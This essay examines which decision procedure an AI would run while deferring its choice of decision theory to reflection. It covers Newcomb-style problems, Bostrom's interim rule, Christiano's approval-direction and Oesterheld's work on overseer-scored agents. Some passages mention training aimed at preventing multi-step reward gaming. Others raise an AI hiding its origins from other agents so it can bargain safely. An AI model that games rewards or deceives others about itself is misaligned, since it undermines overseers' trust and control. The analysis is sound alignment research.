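# The decision procedure an AI must use before its reflection on decision theory finishes

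## Decision theories, commitments and the idea of leaving the choice to an AI

Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational, given what the chooser believes and values. A decision theory is one account of this, and philosophers have produced several conflicting ones. The conflicts rarely matter in everyday life, but they do matter when somebody else can predict the choice, when two agents think so alike that one's choice is evidence of the other's, or when an agent would gain by limiting its own future options. An advanced AI could face such situations far more often than a person does, because other agents may be able to copy it or read its code.

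Some researchers have proposed that an AI's developers need not choose a decision theory for it. The AI would find the right one by its own reflection, or would try to predict what an idealised process of reflection would conclude. Both are forms of deferral. The AI still has to act while the reflection is going on, and the method it uses to choose in the meantime is its interim rule.

### Newcomb's problem

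The standard case for telling decision theories apart comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already predicted the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows all of this.

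| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected outcome, given that one performs it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Taking one box is then strong evidence that the million is there, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. So EDT recommends taking one box. With these payoffs, it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is barely better than chance.

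Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The prediction has already been made, so nothing the agent does now can change it. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so CDT recommends taking both.

The usual complaint against CDT is that its followers end up with less money than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists accept this but deny that it counts against their theory. They argue that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who finds the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The philosopher Howard Sobel held that this remains true even if the predictor is never wrong.

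EDT and CDT also disagree in cases without a far-fetched predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two isolated players each do better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are psychological twins who know that they think alike, one player's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate too, but does not cause it. EDT therefore recommends cooperating, while CDT recommends defecting. Two copies of one AI program could be in roughly this position.

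### Updateless choice

An agent that follows CDT or EDT judges its options by what it believes at the moment of choosing. An updateless agent instead picks the policy (a plan of what to do for each thing it might observe) that looks best from an earlier state of belief, and keeps to it whatever it later learns.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gives a case that distinguishes this from the other two. Omega, an honest and very accurate predictor, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. On heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks for the $100.

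At that moment, paying loses $100 and gains nothing, so on the usual reading of the case both CDT and EDT recommend refusing. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. The updateless agent therefore pays, even though it knows that the coin has landed, that it will never receive the $10,000 and that Omega will not come back, which is why many people find the recommendation absurd.

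The calculation also depends on which earlier beliefs the agent goes back to. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader imagined a rival predictor that gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would refuse Omega. If the earlier beliefs assign probability p to the rival and 1 − p to Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only while p is below about one third. An instruction to be updateless therefore has to specify the starting beliefs, and an updateless agent does not correct a poor choice of them merely by learning more.

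### A standard and a method

A decision theory is a standard for judging choices, while a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to make them. The two can differ for ordinary practical reasons. A courier may accept that the best route is the one with the lowest expected travel time but still follow the rule "take the ring road", because working out the best route each morning would take more time than it saved.

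Newcomb's problem gives a stranger example. Suppose an AI that accepts CDT learns on Monday that a predictor will scan its code on Tuesday and offer it the two boxes on Wednesday. If the AI rewrites itself on Monday to take only the opaque box, this will cause the predictor to put the million in, so CDT recommends the rewrite. On Wednesday the AI takes one box and, by the standard it still accepts, gives up $1,000 by doing so. Following CDT has led it to run a decision procedure that CDT would fault.

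Defenders of CDT do not see this as a problem for the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that cultivating a disposition to take one box may be rational even though taking one box is not. Wolfgang Schwarz, who thinks two-boxing is clearly right, treats it as uncontroversial in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that anyone who can bind themselves to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. According to a comment on *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, James Joyce, who wrote a book on CDT, agrees that causal decision theorists would want to turn themselves into one-boxers.

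When the AI rewrites its own code, it makes a commitment, which is a restriction that an agent places on its own later choices and that others can detect and respond to. The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* uses a case called Parfit's Hitchhiker to show why commitments are useful. A near-perfect predictor finds a traveller dying of thirst in the desert and will drive them to the city only if it predicts that they will pay $1,000 on arrival. Nothing forces the traveller to pay once they arrive, so one who waits until then to decide would keep the money, and therefore never gets the lift. Committing to pay beforehand saves the traveller's life at a cost of $1,000.

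Commitments of this kind can also go horribly wrong. The same essay adapts a case by the philosopher William MacAskill, in which an agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover the living room in glitter, which will take a few hours to clean up. The left-hand box is transparent and holds a live bomb. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected the agent to choose right, and would have left the box empty if it had expected left. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. For an agent that weighs tiny risks in the ordinary way, "take left" is the better policy to adopt in advance, because it almost certainly avoids both the cleaning and the bomb. But if the predictor errs, an agent that keeps to the policy sees the bomb, takes the box anyway and burns to death.

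Critics say that no theory with this result can be an account of rational choice. The essay suggests conceding the word "rational" to them and asking instead which commitments to make, though its author doubts that this works in the end. I think the people who build an AI face a practical question however the dispute over the word is settled, because they have to install some procedure, and that procedure will either pay Omega or not.

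### Chicken and the ultimatum game

Commitments matter most between agents who can watch each other. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each must swerve or go straight. In this example, if both swerve, both score 0. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other scores +1. If neither swerves, they crash and both score −10. Each driver's best reply is the opposite of what the other does. With these numbers, a driver who thinks the other is more than 10% likely to go straight does better to swerve.

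Now suppose one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other can see. The other driver knows that the first can no longer swerve, and swerving (−1) beats crashing (−10). The first driver gets +1 by having removed an option. This works only if the other driver sees the wheel go and can still swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. This is the danger in a commitment race, where each side gains by committing before it has learned or thought about the other's commitments.

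In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say $100, with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who looks only at the effects of the present choice accepts any offer above zero, since $1 is more than nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers $1. But if the responder has visibly committed, before the offer, to refusing anything under $50, the proposer's best offer is $50. The proposer can also benefit from committing first. If the proposer visibly commits to offering $1 and ignoring whatever the responder announces, a responder who is still free to choose can only get $1 or nothing.

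In both Chicken and the ultimatum game, the side that commits first does better, but if the two sides make incompatible commitments, they crash in Chicken and lose the $100 in the ultimatum game. The other side chooses its move by guessing what an agent's decision procedure will do, so the procedure affects the agent's payoff even before the agent moves.

### Describing a process in place of a standard

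With indirect normativity, builders set an AI's goal by describing a process that would find the right standard, rather than by stating the standard itself. The AI then acts on its best estimate of what that process would find. Pablo's entry *Indirect normativity*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of pointing the AI to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the idea well known. Similarly, a parent might write a will instructing the executor to divide the estate "as my children would think fair after a year of calm discussion". The parent doesn't need to know what is fair, as long as the chosen process would find out.

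People usually discuss the approach in relation to moral values. *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on Arbital by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, extends it to decision theory, which looks like a good candidate for two reasons.

Experts disagree about decision theory. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports philosophers' answers from 2020. Of the 1,071 who took a position on Newcomb's problem, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31.19% towards one, while 30.81% gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Among 48 decision theorists in the survey, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one. This majority settles less than it seems to, because a two-boxer can consistently advise an AI to bind itself to one-boxing.

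Observation does not clearly settle the dispute either. In a thousand runs of Newcomb's problem, one-boxers would leave richer, but both camps already expect this. Everyday choices are no more helpful, because the act that is good news is usually also the act with good effects. Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot decide between CDT and EDT.

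*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) argues that choosing the theory whose followers do best gives very little guidance, because what it means to do better under uncertainty is itself in dispute. It could mean the payoff an act causes, the payoff it is evidence for, or the payoff of the policy as seen from earlier, and each measure favours its own theory. One reader objected, in the discussion under the paper, that winning is a fine test for Newcomb's problem, since some cells of the payoff table describe situations that would never arise with an accurate predictor. That may be right, but it is an argument about which possibilities should count, and no record of winnings could establish it.

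Philosophers can still make progress through argument where observation cannot help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites recent proofs that only CDT maximises the expectation of actual value and respects the value of information, but opponents can ask why those properties should decide the matter. A very capable AI might handle a question that depends on long chains of argument better than people do, but its answer would be hard to check because it would rest on argument that no experiment can test.

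### The interim problem

Reflection of this kind takes time, during which predictors form their predictions and other agents make their offers. It also takes computing power and other resources, which the AI must obtain and could have used for something else. At every step, the AI must also choose what to examine and whether to stop.

An AI that is still reflecting on decision theory already follows some decision procedure, because its code turns what it observes into what it does. Making no commitments and answering no offers until it has finished thinking is also a policy, and the other driver in Chicken can plan around it. In his essay, Christiano asks that the AI "behave sensibly in the interim", but it is hard to say what counts as sensible before anyone knows which decision theory to judge by.

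The interim problem, then, is which decision procedure an AI should run from its first action until its reflection on decision theory has finished. That procedure has to decide four things:

- Ordinary acts, such as which supplier to pay or which experiment to run. CDT, EDT and updateless choice mostly agree about these, so an error in the rule will often cost little.
- Commitments: whether to bind itself, to what, and how early. Here the theories differ, and a binding that holds will outlast the AI's reasons for making it.
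- Bargaining, including what to offer, what to refuse and how to respond to other agents' commitments. The other side may set the deadline.
- How to reflect: which arguments to examine and in what order, how much to spend on them, whether to learn what other agents have committed to, and when to call the question closed. These are decisions too, so the AI has to make them by the interim rule, before it has the theory that they are meant to find.

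## How deferral proposals deal with the time before an answer exists

Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano have each described how an AI could leave the choice of decision theory to reflection, and both saw that it would have to act before the reflection ended. Bostrom proposes a separate interim rule but leaves its content open. Christiano looked for a single instruction that would apply both before and after the AI reached an answer.

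### Bostrom's D and D′

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists four design choices for a superintelligent AI: its goals, its decision theory, its way of forming beliefs, and whether people review its plans before it carries them out. He thinks a flawed decision theory might be disastrous. The AI's decision theory could determine, for example, whether other superintelligences can trade with it or extort it. He sees writing the theory in directly as risky, because researchers had only recently discovered many of the problems that might break the leading candidates, and there may be more.

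He therefore considers an indirect approach, which works roughly like this:

1. The builders tell the AI to use the decision theory D that "we would have wanted it to use had we thought long and hard" about it. They don't have to know which theory D is.
2. They also give it an interim theory, D′, which it can use straight away.
3. The AI follows D′ in everything it does, including its search for D.
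4. Once it has found D, it drops D′ and uses D.

The search in step 3 can run into the same problems that D is meant to solve. Suppose the AI needs to rent a large computer for the search and can pay only afterwards. The owner has read the AI's code and will rent the machine only to an AI that will pay, so this is another case of Parfit's Hitchhiker. If D′ is a form of CDT that gives the AI no way to commit itself to paying, and nothing else would force it to pay, the AI would keep the money once the search was over. The owner foresees this, so the AI has to look for D without the computer.

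Bostrom worries that the AI could do something irreversible during the search, such as permanently rewriting itself to run on a flawed theory. He mentions two candidates for D′: a mixture of the AI's current guesses about D, weighted by their probabilities, and a deliberately simple theory that ignores exotic considerations. He doesn't claim to know how to make either work.

In a note, he also suggests that if the AI's values come from idealised people who know which decision theory it runs, those people could choose values that cancel out the theory's errors. *chantiel's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, similarly proposes giving the AI a simple theory such as EDT and adjusting its values until it makes good choices.

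For example, when Omega asks for $100, an EDT agent on the usual reading refuses to pay. If it also values the act of paying at $150 in itself, it pays. But whoever chose the figure of $150 had already decided that the AI ought to pay. The adjustment therefore leaves the decision to the people who set the AI's values instead of to its decision procedure. Christiano's proposal leaves even more to them, because it attaches all of the value to actions.

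### Christiano's step from worlds to actions

Christiano's essay on Arbital starts from a more familiar design. Let U(w) be how good he would judge a possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. He would like a powerful AI to take the action a with the highest value of

E[U(w) | do(a)],

which is the expected value of the world given that the AI does a. This formula leaves open how likely the AI should think each world is. It also leaves open what "given that the AI does a" means. In CDT it means reaching in from outside and setting the act to a, while everything that came before stays as it was. In EDT it means learning the news that the AI does a. Anyone who completes the formula has to choose between these readings, and so has to choose a decision theory.

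Christiano's alternative is to define

U′(a) = how good he would judge the action a to be, after idealised reflection,

and to have the AI take the action with the highest E[U′(a)]. The new formula doesn't mention worlds or do(a). All the thinking about what an action leads to, and about what "leads to" should mean, now belongs to the reflection, and the AI only has to predict the verdict. Christiano admits that this feels like cheating. An AI still needs some way to reason about the effects of its actions, and he doesn't claim to have made that easier. His hope is that people can avoid committing themselves to one definition before they understand the subject.

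Christiano's argument has three premises. The first is that U′ is no harder to define than U. People might have to think for a very long time, and change a great deal, before they could judge something as vast as a possible world, whereas actions are more familiar. One might object that judging an action requires working out its consequences, which could take more foresight than any person has. He replies that the judge (the person who has been through the idealised reflection) only needs to be as wise as the AI. If the AI can't foresee a consequence, it can't predict that the judge would like it, so the consequence doesn't affect its choice.

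Requiring a judge as wise as a superintelligence is still demanding, but U needs a judge wise enough to evaluate the entire future, so I think the comparison holds. This doesn't show that we can write either definition. In a second essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano accepts that nobody has a good definition of "the user" or "reflection", which both designs need.

The second premise is that U′ is as usable as U. If a program can estimate E[U(w) | do(a)], however that expectation is defined, it can probably estimate E[U′(a)] too. This seems plausible because both estimates require predicting what a process of reflection would conclude.

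The third premise is that an AI unsure about U′ will behave sensibly in the meantime. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the judge would score an irreversible plan at +10 and a 30% chance of −1,000, while waiting would score 0. The plan's expected score is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −293, so the AI waits. Christiano thinks this caution carries over to decision theory. If people can already see that their best current theory has repugnant implications, the AI can predict that they would disapprove of acting on them.

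I find this premise the weakest of the three. It covers errors that almost everyone would recognise, but an AI trying to predict what reflection would conclude about Newcomb's problem has little evidence, because the people who have reflected on it most still disagree. Waiting also isn't always a safe choice with a score of zero, because a driver in Chicken keeps driving straight ahead while working out the judge's verdict.

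### Maximising approval is still a decision rule

Christiano's rule, "Take the action with the highest expected U′", is itself a decision rule, so he hasn't avoided choosing one. For instance, it tells the AI to maximise an expectation, which some people would dispute. Suppose the AI sees a one-in-a-billion chance that the judge would give some bizarre action a score of a trillion. That chance adds 1,000 to the action's expected score, which may be enough to put it above every sensible action. Builders would therefore at least have to cap the scores, although Christiano counts it as an advantage that they wouldn't have to think about small probabilities.

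The rule, though, need not carry over to the AI's successors. A CDT agent uses CDT to decide what its successor should be like. An AI that maximises predicted approval builds the successor it expects the judge to approve of, and the judge can reject the theory the AI has been using. In his second Arbital essay, Christiano makes this point about the probabilities an AI gives to unsolved mathematical questions. The AI may need some such probabilities to work at all, but it would not try to pass them on to later AIs. A mistake in the rule can still spoil what the AI does in the interim, but the AI has no reason to preserve the mistake.

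The rule may be neutral between CDT and EDT. If the AI's choice neither affects the judge's verdicts nor provides evidence about them, an action's expected score is the same under both theories, so both recommend the action with the highest score. Whether this condition holds depends partly on what the judge knows.

### What the judge may know

Christiano's second essay also claims that the judge needs to know everything the AI knows and nothing more. He gives the example of an AI that must choose between two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Suppose the AI's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in A. A judge with the same evidence would approve of choosing A. If the judge had looked inside the boxes and would approve only of the one with the diamond, the AI would still choose A, because A would have a 70% chance of approval, so the judge's extra knowledge makes no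 difference.

In Newcomb's problem it does make a difference. Here are the scores, in dollars, that different judges would give each act if the predictor is 99% accurate:

| Judge | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the million in the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Sees that the opaque box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Can't see inside, uses EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Can't see inside, uses CDT, thinks the million 50% likely | $500,000 | $501,000 |

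In Newcomb's problem, a judge who can see inside the opaque box scores taking both boxes $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever the opaque box contains. Schwarz's *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* discusses this as an argument for two-boxing, since a friend who had inspected the opaque box would advise taking both no matter what she had found. A judge who uses EDT agrees once she has looked, because the choice is no longer evidence of anything she doesn't know. A judge who favours updateless choice might still approve of taking one box, since she would be scoring the policy rather than the individual choice.

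If the builders let the judge look, CDT and EDT give the same verdict, so the builders no longer need reflection to choose between them. By deciding what the judge may know, the builders partly make the choice they meant to defer. Christiano presents the condition that the judge know "nothing more" than the AI as a way to save effort, since such a judge needs no outlandish reflection. For problems like Newcomb's, the condition would have to be a strict limit.

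The AI must also turn the judge's scores into a choice, so its own decision theory still affects what it does. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the judge can see inside the boxes and the AI can't. If the AI chooses the act the judge would prefer, it takes both boxes. If it maximises its expected score and treats its own act as evidence, it takes only one, as an EDT agent would without a judge.

### Whose decision theory governs the result

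Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, worked out when this happens. An approval-directed agent picks its action to get the highest score from an overseer. Oesterheld uses it as a model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards it receives. He assumes the overseer's score estimates how much value the world contains. Two decision theories are then involved, the one the overseer uses to calculate the score and the one the agent uses to maximise it.

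The overseer observes the action a and perhaps some information o about the world. An EDT overseer scores the action as E[U | a, o], and a CDT overseer scores it as E[U | do(a), o]. The agent ranks its actions by the expected value of this score R, which is E[R | a] if the agent uses EDT and E[R | do(a)] if it uses CDT. Oesterheld compares two versions of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. In one, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made. In the other, the money is secretly put towards the agent's goals, so the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took.

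| | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent, EDT overseer | Both boxes | One box |
| EDT agent, CDT overseer | One box | Both boxes |

If the overseer sees how much money the agent gets, the agent's decision theory determines the choice. The overseer then knows everything relevant about the result, so EDT and CDT overseers give the same score, and the agent in effect maximises money by its own theory. The overseer's theory determines the choice if the overseer sees only the act. An EDT overseer scores taking one box at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and taking both at 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. The score for each act is fixed before the agent chooses, so CDT and EDT agents both prefer the act with the higher score.

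Oesterheld points out that a CDT overseer who reports her best estimate of what the agent earned will reward one-boxing, because causal decision theorists agree that an agent who took both boxes has probably made only $1,000. To get the agent to take both boxes, as CDT recommends, she has to give scores that she knows are poor estimates of its earnings.

Real overseers will often learn something from both the act and the world. Oesterheld proves his result only for the two extremes, in which the overseer learns from just one of them, but his example can be extended. Suppose a CDT agent has an EDT overseer who sees the money on a random fraction of occasions and otherwise scores the act alone. When she doesn't see the money, taking one box scores $799,000 more than taking both. When she does, the agent reckons that taking both scores $1,000 more. The agent therefore takes one box unless the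 overseer sees the money more than 799 times in 800. With stakes like these, the overseer's theory can determine the agent's choice even if she rarely scores the act alone.

For deferral to work, the overseer's decision theory has to govern the agent's choices, because the overseer is the one who has done the reflecting. To ensure this, Oesterheld advises that the overseer score the action before observing anything new about the world. He reports that Christiano also thinks it crucial that the overseer look only at the action. Scores given this way are less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. Builders who want the overseer to look at results as well have to make sure that the overseer's and the agent's decision theories are both right, so they can no longer defer the question.

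The result also relies on Oesterheld's assumption that any private information the overseer has about how to score is independent of the agent's act. This could fail for an advanced AI whose thinking resembles the overseer's, because it may treat its own choice as evidence of her verdict. The agent's decision theory can then affect its choice even though the overseer sees only the act. Suppose the overseer gives a score of 1 to the act she approves of and 0 to the other, and the AI thinks it 55% likely that she favours taking both boxes. Taking one box would make the AI 80% confident that she favours one, and taking both would make it 70% confident that she favours both. A CDT agent compares 0.55 with 0.45 and takes both boxes, while an EDT agent compares 0.8 with 0.7 and takes one.

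*MONA*, a method for training AI systems that Filan (2025) discussed in an interview with David Lindner of Google DeepMind, already uses an overseer's approval. The agent's training gives it no foresight of its own, so it comes to value a long-term strategy only if the overseer predicted that the strategy would pay off. The aim is to stop AI systems from gaming their rewards over several steps, not to address Newcomb's problem. But if the overseer scores each act before seeing the results, Oesterheld's analysis suggests that the overseer's decision theory will govern the agent's choices.

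Oesterheld left open which decision theory, if any, describes how current learning algorithms maximise reward. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, have since studied some of the theoretical questions for one family of these algorithms.

### Deciding how to think

At the end of his first essay, Christiano says that a superintelligent AI probably won't calculate E[U′(a)] for every possible action and then take the best. It will have to decide what to think about, for how long and by what method. Some version of "maximise U" might be a very useful principle for organising these decisions, and he isn't sure that "maximise U′" could replace it. He considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, though he calls the case "weaker and more subtle than is often assumed".

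Bostrom points out in another note to *Superintelligence* that an AI can't evaluate every step of its thinking before taking it. Estimating the value of one action takes many steps of computation, and if the AI had to evaluate each of those first, it could never start. It has to evaluate a limited number of important options and use rules of thumb to find them. Those rules of thumb are part of its interim rule, even if nobody thinks of them as a decision theory.

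I think Christiano gives the best reply in his second essay. The AI could make each internal decision in whatever way most improves the judge's opinion of the action it finally takes. It might use a poor decision theory to do this, but the judge would score bad final actions badly, and the AI could correct its methods over time. The poor theory would do lasting harm only if it led to irreversible trouble during a single action, which he finds mostly implausible. He offers extortion as a possible exception, though he doesn't take it very seriously. Someone might run many copies of the part of the AI that manages its memory, and reward those copies for forgetting a critical fact, so that the real one forgets it too.

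How reassuring this is depends on what counts as a single action. If the action is sending one email, there isn't much time for things to go wrong. If it is delivering a report after a month of research on decision theory, then before the judge has anything to score, the AI may have chosen which arguments to read, studied its rivals and let them observe how it reasons. Christiano allows that an "action" could include every internal decision, but then the AI has to predict far more verdicts, and it still has to decide how much thought to give each one.

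### Computing the reflection without its guidance

Another contributor raised a more basic objection in reply to chantiel. The judge's verdicts aren't available at the start, so the AI has to plan and act without their guidance to compute them. In the extreme case, an AI could turn everything within reach into a computer to find out whether it should have done so.

The best reply in that exchange is that every action the AI takes, including every step towards a better prediction, should be its best current guess at what the judge would want, rather than something it does before consulting her. No sensible judge would want the AI to destroy the world to compute her opinion, and the AI can work that out without a huge computer. The builders could also train it to predict the judge reasonably well before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous. The objector had allowed from the start that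 exact computation is probably pointless if the AI can make useful predictions without it. But the objector also argued that an AI that merely carried out the judge's decisions would not survive the danger from other AIs, whereas one with a sound enough decision theory might.

I think the reply succeeds against the extreme case, where a rough prediction is enough. It helps much less when the verdict depends on the disputed parts of decision theory. An AI that has to decide today whether to pay Omega, or whether to commit before a rival does, can't rely on a rough prediction, because a little more reflection might reverse it. It could use more time and computing power to make a better prediction, but it would need its interim rule to decide whether that was worthwhile.

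Christiano's preferred version avoids some of this by using real people as judges. They would score the AI's proposed actions with help from other AI systems, and the AI would learn from their scores. This would give the AI some guidance from the beginning, but the reflection behind each score might last about a week. Decision theorists have disagreed about Newcomb's problem since 1969, so a week of reflection would probably not settle it, and what the AI learned about such cases would depend on who did the scoring.

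## Whether the starting decision theory shapes where reflection ends

An AI uses its interim decision rule to run its reflection, so the rule may influence which decision theory the AI ends up with. If every interim rule led to the same theory, a poor rule would do damage only while the reflection lasted, and builders could install something simple and let the AI improve on it.

### The case for self-correction

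The optimistic argument is that a self-improving AI would examine its decision theory as it would any other part of itself, test how well it works, and replace it if it works badly. Human researchers have noticed that a CDT agent does badly against predictors and may be exploitable by other agents, so a more capable AI would notice too. It could then fix the flaw before it met an agent able to exploit it.

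Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, allow for something like this. They write that people need not solve every problem in advance, because early smarter-than-human systems could do some of the design work, as long as people could trust the research. Michael Cohen went further in a 2018 exchange with the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Cohen gave a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals a better than 99% chance of securing a good future. He knew that such an agent would soon rewrite itself, and he trusted whatever it became.

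The optimistic argument looks sound for most parts of an AI. The AI can compare an old and a new face-recognition program, for example, by running both on the same photographs and counting the errors. It has no such independent test for its decision theory, because it uses that theory to decide which replacement is better. A CDT agent looks for the replacement whose adoption would have the best effects, and an EDT agent looks for the one whose adoption would be the best news.

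### Son-of-CDT

Son-of-CDT is the agent that a CDT agent would build or turn itself into if it could rewrite its own decision procedure. It differs from an ordinary CDT agent because it takes one box in some versions of Newcomb's problem, but it isn't an updateless agent either.

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at noon on Tuesday. On Wednesday it will play Newcomb's problem against two predictors, each right 99% of the time. The evening predictor will scan the agent after the rewrite. The morning predictor scanned it before the rewrite, worked out what it would turn itself into, and has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty.

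The agent gains by making its successor take one box from the evening predictor, as it would with any predictor whose scan is still to come. But nothing the agent does at noon can change what the morning predictor has put in the box, so it makes its successor take both boxes in that game rather than give up $1,000. The morning predictor has probably foreseen this and left the box empty.

An EDT agent in the same position would instead build a successor that takes one box from both predictors. It hasn't seen inside the morning predictor's box, and deciding to build a successor that takes one box would be strong evidence that the predictor foresaw this and put the million in. But EDT also has a shortcoming, because an agent that already knows at noon that Omega's coin has landed tails gains nothing, on the usual reading, by building a successor that pays, whereas an updateless agent pays anyway.

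| Situation | CDT agent's successor | EDT agent's successor | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, scan after the rewrite | One box | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, scan before the rewrite, box unseen | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Omega predicts and tosses the coin after the rewrite | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Agent knows of tails before the rewrite | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

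The three agents in the table disagree only about some of what happened before the rewrite. More intelligence doesn't remove the disagreement. Son-of-CDT can calculate exactly how much richer the EDT agent's successor will be after meeting the morning predictor, but it still sees no action that would cause it to receive the million, so by its own standard it has nothing left to fix. In this sense decision theory has several stable end points, and the one an agent reaches by rewriting itself depends on the decision theory it started with.

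The same holds for the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. A CDT agent will make its successor cooperate with twins whose behaviour depends on the rewrite, such as copies made of the successor next week, but not with a twin too far away for it to affect. Soares and Fallenstein count this reasoning as a plain error, because if two agents run identical code, one can't defect while the other cooperates. They also admit that nobody has a full account of the alternative. It is unclear whether two programs count as copies when they run the same algorithm in different programming languages, or when they do the same thing only 98% of the time.

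How much an AI would lose by ending as Son-of-CDT depends on how much other agents have decided before the rewrite. An AI that rewrites itself within minutes, before anybody has studied its design, may lose very little, but one that does so after years in public use may lose more, because others could study it throughout that time.

### An opponent who demands $9.99

Yudkowsky argued in the 2018 exchange that the loss could be nearly total. His example is an ultimatum game over $10 in which a CDT agent makes the offer. The responder follows logical decision theory (LDT), a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure. The responder refuses any offer short of $9.99. The CDT agent then reasons like this:

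1. The responder will refuse less than $9.99 whatever I do. If I offer $9.99 I keep one cent, and if I offer less I keep nothing, so I should offer $9.99.
2. I could build a stubborn successor that never offers more than $5.
3. But the responder has worked out how agents like me reason, and it will go on refusing. A stubborn successor would get nothing and a compliant one would get a cent.
4. I should therefore build the compliant successor.

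The responder gains by holding out for $9.99 because it foresaw step 4. An LDT agent making the offer would disagree with step 3, because it would think the responder's policy depended on the LDT agent's own reasoning. If the LDT agent decided to offer $5 and no more, a responder who had predicted this would have known that holding out would gain nothing. Yudkowsky concluded that CDT agents and the agents they build lose every contest of this kind, although he thought a CDT agent might be usable for a narrow task under tight restrictions.

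Cohen objected that the responder has no clear way to decide which agents to treat like this. It can't single out every agent that came into existence after some CDT agent, because some people have already reasoned causally, so the rule would cover all future AIs. If it treats any kind of later agent fairly, the CDT agent will build that kind. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would all tend to build, so the responder can recognise it by how it works. Cohen was not persuaded, because what a CDT agent builds depends on the opponents it expects its successor to meet.

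Cohen's objection is strongest when the responder doesn't exist yet. A later responder will find a successor already in place and decide how to treat it. The successor's design is then an effect of the CDT agent's choice, and CDT takes such effects into account. If the successor is stubborn and will only ever offer $5, the responder must choose between $5 and nothing. To hold out, the responder must expect to meet enough compliant successors to make up for the stubborn ones. If a fraction f of them are compliant, holding out earns $9.99 × f on average and accepting half earns $5, so f must exceed about 50%. The CDT agent has to guess whether the responder will hold out, and the responder's decision depends on what it thinks CDT agents guess. The example is more convincing when the responder has already worked out what the CDT agent will do, or when the agent can't influence the responder.

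Linda Linsefors pointed out in the same exchange that the responder also has to know the successor's history to exploit it. If the successor could pass for an agent that had always followed LDT, or merely leave the responder unsure, it might escape exploitation. The AI would then have to hide its origins from agents that may be able to read its code and records. Builders may also dislike having an AI that must deceive others about itself to bargain safely.

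Cohen also argued that the first AI of this kind, if nothing limited its abilities, would gain a decisive lead and prevent anyone from ever building a rival, so it would never meet the responder. He admitted that relying on this would concede a good deal. The original claim was that the AI would repair its decision theory, and this argument supports only the claim that the flaw would never harm it.

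### Rewriting and being persuaded

A CDT agent that turns itself into Son-of-CDT is applying CDT to a question about its own code, not changing its mind about decision theory. A philosopher who gives up CDT after reading a good argument for EDT does change her mind, and she does so without first working out whether believing in EDT would lead to better outcomes. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory, drew this distinction in a comment on the seed-AI argument. He hoped that an AI would solve decision theory by doing good philosophy, and would put philosophy ahead of most other uses of its computing power.

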